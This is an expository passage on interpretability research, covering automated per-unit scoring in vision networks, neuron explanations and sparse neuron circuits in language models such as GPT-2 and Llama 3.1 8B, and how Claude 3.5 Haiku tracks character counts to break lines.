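Human judgements are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. For a new image q, it calculates

D(q) = similarity to strongly exciting images − similarity to weakly exciting images

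The estimated chance of a correct answer is then

p = σ(α · [D(q₁) − D(q₂)])

where q₁ is the image that excites the unit more and q₂ the one that excites it less. The function σ turns the difference into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the estimated limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick units that should be especially easy or hard, then tested those units with 236 new participants. The predictions held for both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

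The preprint *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* applied its automated interpretability score to more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, but they may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

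The Circuits team studied InceptionV1, which seems unusually well suited to interpreting single neurons. The differences between models are small, but success with InceptionV1 may still make neurons in general look easier to interpret than they are.

A high score shows that a unit's extreme images look alike, but not that the unit detects something useful or that anyone could explain its connections. In the ResNet-50 that the preprint follows through training, units already score well above chance when the weights are still random. The score rises to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declines as accuracy improves.

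### Comparisons with animal brains

Neuroscientists knew of curve detectors before the Circuits work. Around 2000, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed drawn shapes to macaque monkeys and found many cells in V4 that respond to a particular kind of curve in a shape's outline, at a particular position relative to the rest of the shape. These cells only partly resemble 3b:379, which responds to a curve without requiring a whole shape around it.

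High-low frequency detectors offer a more interesting comparison because the researchers had not expected them. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that finding a feature in an artificial network before biologists found it in a brain would be very strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that these detectors might be such a feature.

In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice. They trained a network to predict the responses of recorded cells, used it to create varied images that should excite each cell, and confirmed in living mice that the images did. Some cells needed a fixed pattern in one part of the window but responded to a texture in the other part even when the texture's details shifted. The border between the two parts tended to match object boundaries where fine and coarse patterns met. These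 cells resemble high-low frequency detectors, but InceptionV1's detectors don't seem to need a fixed pattern on either side.

If brains and networks independently develop similar detectors, it is probably because the same clues in natural images are useful to both. That would make it harder to dismiss these neurons as accidents of one architecture or training run. It would not show that the brain computes its responses the same way, because different connections can produce similar responses. Researchers can inspect InceptionV1's weights, but recordings of a brain cell's responses reveal little about its inputs.

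The known matches may also be exceptions. There are thousands of network neurons and many kinds of brain cell to compare, so some would resemble each other by chance. A stronger test would be to choose features from a network before anyone has looked for them in an animal, and to report the failures along with the matches.

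## Whether single neurons explain language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Some researchers have asked whether each neuron in such a model has a single meaning, as 3b:379 seems to. Others have asked whether a small set of neurons accounts for a behavior such as making a verb agree with its subject. These questions can have different answers, because a neuron with several meanings may still have one identifiable function on a particular kind of text.

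### Neurons in an MLP block

As in a vision transformer, every layer of a language model reads the residual stream, a vector for each token, and adds to it. The neurons are in the MLP blocks, between two matrices of weights. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each block computes (leaving out a final bias)

h = f(W₁x + b)

m = W₂h

where x is the token's rescaled vector and f is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix is known as the down-projection because it turns the long list h into a shorter vector m, the block's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, but m has only 4,096 numbers. The whole model has about 459,000 neurons.

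Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums of the same input:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) · (W_up x)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

The multiplication is entry by entry, and σ(z) increases from 0 to 1 as z grows. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so researchers describe the two signs separately. For example, L23/N8079− means neuron 8079 of layer 23 when its activation is negative.

The nonlinearity acts on each entry of h separately, so h has a privileged basis. No such nonlinearity acts on the residual stream or m, but some papers also call the entries of these vectors neurons.

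Feature visualization, a tool for studying vision networks, works poorly on language models. It changes an image's pixels a little at each step, but text can't be changed gradually. Optimization can find a vector between "cat" and "dog", for example, but no text corresponds to it. Researchers therefore rely mostly on examples of real text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes studies that instead feed a model short synthetic word sequences and look for a theme among those that activate a neuron most strongly.

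Weights are also harder to follow in language models. A curve detector in layer 3b takes its input from layer 3a, but a transformer neuron takes in a sum of contributions from every earlier layer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers in which a neuron in the earlier layer can directly affect one in the later layer. Attention makes the weights harder still to follow because it moves information between tokens in a way that depends on the text.

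### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly top examples can mislead. BERT is a language model from 2018. The team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it and looked at which ones most excited each neuron. The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each collection, but the theme kept changing:

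| Collection | Sentences | What the top examples shared |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Someone with only the first collection would have called this a neuron for song titles.

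To find out how common the problem is, the team had two people look for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 random sets of ten sentences. Neither person knew whether a set was random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

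Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in one may have little in common with those in another. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within a region, so the most extreme ones often resemble each other whichever direction is chosen. Third, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others. The second reason would also explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw themes in random directions of a vision network.

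The result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than it seems. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a marker token at the start of each sentence. No nonlinearity acts on those numbers separately, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions.

However, the warning about datasets applies to any kind of unit. Curve detectors passed a test on different kinds of images, responding to drawn curves as well as to photographs.

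Some properties of BERT's neurons did hold across collections. The team divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. Most were very common words, such as "can", "is" and "are". BERT therefore has some directions with a stable relation to the text, but top examples are a poor way to find them.

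*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may not be subject to the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one next token, which should be the same whatever the surrounding text. The top examples for the neurons it studied came from at least two parts of a varied corpus. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron might reach its maximum activation in only one type of text, and it leaves weaker activations for later work.

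### Explanations written by GPT-4

People also take a long time to read top examples. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to read them instead. Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the photographs for neuron 3b:379 by hand, came up with the idea.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the procedure. GPT-4 receives passages in which a neuron is active and writes a short explanation. It then receives the explanation with a passage and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

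The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when the team trained models with a different activation function. Scores were lower for larger models, perhaps because later layers are harder to explain.

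A low score can mean that the neuron has several meanings, that it has one meaning people have no word for, or that GPT-4 missed the pattern. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, so the 0.3% isn't an estimate of the share of GPT-2 neurons that have a single meaning.

High scores can also mislead, because they depend on the test text. Suppose a neuron fires only for years from 2010 to 2019, and the explanation is "years". If every year in the test passages falls in that decade, the explanation predicts the neuron's activity perfectly. But if a more ordinary sample of 1,000 tokens contains ten years from that decade and thirty from other decades, the explanation wrongly predicts activity for the thirty, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity drops to 0.49.

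Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations in two stricter ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their observational test treats an explanation as the claim that the neuron fires for all text that refers to a concept and for no other text. In the example, the explanation "years" would fail this test because, although the neuron fires only for years, it doesn't fire for three quarters of them.

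Their intervention test checks the causal claim that the model uses the neuron to pass on information about the concept in the explanation. If a neuron carries the year, for example, changing its activation should change what the model writes next about the date. Even the most confident GPT-4 explanations had high error rates on the first test, and the intervention test found little or no causal effect.

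A high error rate means that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but a missing causal effect could also occur when the explanation is right and many other neurons carry the same information, as happened when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced single activations in CLIP. Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right level of analysis.

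Much of the later work applied the same method to units other than single neurons. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a similar procedure to label the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Claude. Others continued to describe single neurons. Also in 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce generated 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one that best predicted its activations.

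### Neurons shared by five GPT-2 models

Another way to look for meaningful neurons is to check which ones recur when a model is retrained from different random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their starting weights. They calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that another model had a neuron that consistently fired on the same inputs.

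This search covered every neuron, unlike the search for counterparts of curve detectors, so it gives the share of neurons that have counterparts. But it is only a mild test of universality because the five models had the same design. It also relies on correlation, which Olah and colleagues considered too weak a standard.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. This fits the study's hypothesis that recurring neurons are likely to be interpretable, but it does not show that the other 95% or more are uninterpretable. Two models could represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons, and then few single neurons would match.

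*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeated the comparison at several stages of training, again with five models. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

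Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also identified what some neurons do from their weights. The residual stream makes this easier in one respect, because a neuron adds directly to the vector from which the model computes its output. If the neuron's activation is h and its outgoing weights are w, its direct contribution to the score of token t is approximately

h · (w · uₜ)

where uₜ is the vector the model uses to score that token. Some neurons raise or lower the scores of a whole set of tokens in this way. Others switch off attention heads, and others change the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible tokens.

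Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the scores gives 51%, 31% and 19%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident. A neuron with this effect may not respond to any particular topic, so the texts that excite it could look unrelated even though its function is simple. Labels based on inputs, including GPT-4's, would not describe that function.

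### How small a circuit of neurons can be

By the time researchers began tracing circuits in large language models, most had replaced neurons as the unit of analysis with features from sparse autoencoders or related methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this was premature. They found circuits of neurons about as small as those built from autoencoder features.

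Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". Some sentences put a distracting phrase between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure of behaviour, m, is the correct verb form's score minus the wrong one's. For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

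To test a circuit C, they replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average. They then do the reverse, averaging the units in the circuit and leaving the others alone. Two scores compare the results with the full model M and with a model in which all the units have their average values, written ∅:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

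A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5.0 for the full model and 0.5 with every unit set to its average. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 4.1/4.5, or 0.91. If m is 0.8 with only the circuit disabled, completeness is 0.3/4.5, or 0.07. Both scores are needed because a second group of neurons might be able to do the same job. The circuit would then have a high faithfulness score, but disabling it would hardly change the model's behaviour.

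Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the earlier work's use of the entries of m, the MLP output after the down-projection, as neurons. When they used the entries of h instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller for the same performance. They suggest that this is because h has a privileged basis and m doesn't. The difference between h and m was also about a factor of 100 in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model.

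The rest of the difference came from how they chose the neurons. Each neuron v gets an attribution score, and the circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores:

attribution(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂m/∂v

Here x is the original sentence and x′ is the same sentence with the number of the subject changed. The gradient of a deep network is noisy, so a common method called integrated gradients averages it over several steps between v(x′) and v(x). Arora and colleagues used a rule called RelP, which calculates the gradient once in a simplified copy of the model:

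| Operation in the model | Treatment under RelP |
|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream | Keep the divisor fixed |
| SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) | Keep σ(z) fixed |
| Attention | Keep the amount of attention to each token fixed |
| Product of the two sums in a neuron | Halve the gradient |

The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, its output is 12. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 · 4 for the first and 4 · 3 for the second, a total of 24. Halving brings the total back to 12, so the contributions add up to the output at every layer.

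The team used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons and ran all the tests on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats one neuron at two tokens as two units, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. When the team chose the circuits without using the changed sentences x′, circuits of neurons were still smaller than circuits of the other kinds of unit taken directly from the model.

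Going from 459,000 neurons to 200 is a large reduction, but the circuit doesn't fully explain subject-verb agreement. It contains only MLP neurons, and the attention heads that could carry information from the subject to the verb keep working throughout. The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many to read one by one, which is how the Circuits team read the weights into a curve detector.

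### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found features for these steps in a Claude model using learned units called cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues wanted to find similar steps in neurons.

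For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some fit their group only loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un".

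They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

One neuron, L23/N8079−, had a strong effect by itself. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The team varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on 50 questions. For most questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to contribute to the step from a state to its capital. This experiment also tests a single neuron's role much more directly than anything reported for CLIP's Spider-Man neuron.

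The six groups are less certain. Choosing 23 neurons for their readable descriptions leaves 234 unexplained and favours neurons that fit the expected steps. The team also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every task. These neurons are not specific to capitals, but the model may need them to answer. Steering random groups of the same size from the same layers would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of neurons.

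### Sparse circuits made of neurons with several uses

A circuit can be small even if its neurons have more than one meaning. For example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. If researchers traced a circuit using only photographs of cats, this neuron would appear in it as a cat detector, and the circuit could be both small and faithful without showing that the neuron also responds to cars.

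Several of Llama's neurons seem to be like this. In the agreement circuit, L19/N12056 has negative activations for plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less consistent, but many are for plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues found clearer examples by giving the model 10,000 addition problems. They looked for neurons whose attribution depends on a digit of the answer, and measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron contributes more to a random problem whose answer has that digit than to one whose answer doesn't.

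| Neuron | Digit of the sum | AUROC | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21/N10677− | Last digit 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| L28/N10436− | Last digit 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 or 1797 |
| L21/N7106+ | Last digit 6 | 0.981 | The word "and" in lists |
| L24/N8034+ | Tens digit 6 | 0.882 | History, especially Lyndon B. Johnson |

None of these descriptions mentions addition, but some are related to it. Years ending in 7 and sums ending in 7 share a digit, and Johnson was president in the 1960s. A broader label might cover both uses of those neurons. It is harder to see what connects the word "and" with sums that end in 1. That neuron may have two meanings, or the description may be wrong.

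The team searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers and found essentially none, except for 2 and 5, which divide 10. This makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should try neurons before training new units. Autoencoders take extra computation to train, and they reproduce a model's activations imperfectly, so their circuits contain error terms that nobody can interpret. This is a good case for including neurons in every comparison. But the agreement tests compare the size of circuits and don't measure how easily a person can understand each unit. Two circuits of 200 units can be equally faithful even if each unit has one meaning in the first circuit and five in the second.

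The paper acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the automatic descriptions need to improve. To test whether L23/N8079− has one meaning, researchers could sample its activations over a wide range of text, as Cammarata did with photographs for 3b:379. They could also steer the neuron while the model answers questions unrelated to capitals.

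### Counting characters along a curve

The closest parallel to curve detectors in a language model comes from a study that did not use neurons as its unit of analysis. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts where lines end in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens of varying length and no picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line to determine whether the next word fits.

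The researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders, with ten million learned features. Ten of the features responded to the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features were active. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors because both are families of overlapping units that cover a continuous quantity. The main difference is that each successive character feature covers a wider range than the one before.

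As with curves, the features may be points on a single continuous shape. The team averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The loop for curve orientation also bends through more than two dimensions, and the paper notes that Gorton had observed similar ripples in InceptionV1's curve features.

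A single number could also store a count, but the model needs to compare the count c with the line width k. If it stored each as one number, multiplying them would give a result that simply grows with the count. Suppose instead that it stores each as an angle, at 2 degrees per character. An attention head can rotate one of them by the equivalent of 8 characters and then compare the two:

cos(2° · (c + 8 − k))

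For a width of 50, this is largest when the count is 42, so the head responds most shortly before the line ends. The same rotation works for any width. Claude's attention heads do something similar with the more complicated curve. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a more precise estimate of the space remaining.

The team then tested whether the model uses the curve. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit. They replaced the part of the activations that represents 42 with the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six-dimensional space strongly affected the predictions only where a line break came next. A similar test on InceptionV1 could show whether its later layers use the loop for curve orientation.

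Dictionaries of different sizes found character-count features with very similar ranges, so the division into ten did not depend only on how many features were available. This partly addresses the worry that an autoencoder can cut a continuous shape into any number of features. Some features did split, with several covering the same range of counts but responding most strongly to lines of different widths. The count also has a natural starting point at the beginning of a line, which may fix where the features fall. Orientation has no such starting point, so the curve features could behave differently.

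A search through single MLP neurons would probably have missed this mechanism. Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting, and each contributes only part of the curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

Knowing which heads mattered helped the researchers find a way to mislead the model. They noticed that some of these heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting it into the prompt about aluminium drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect came mostly from code.
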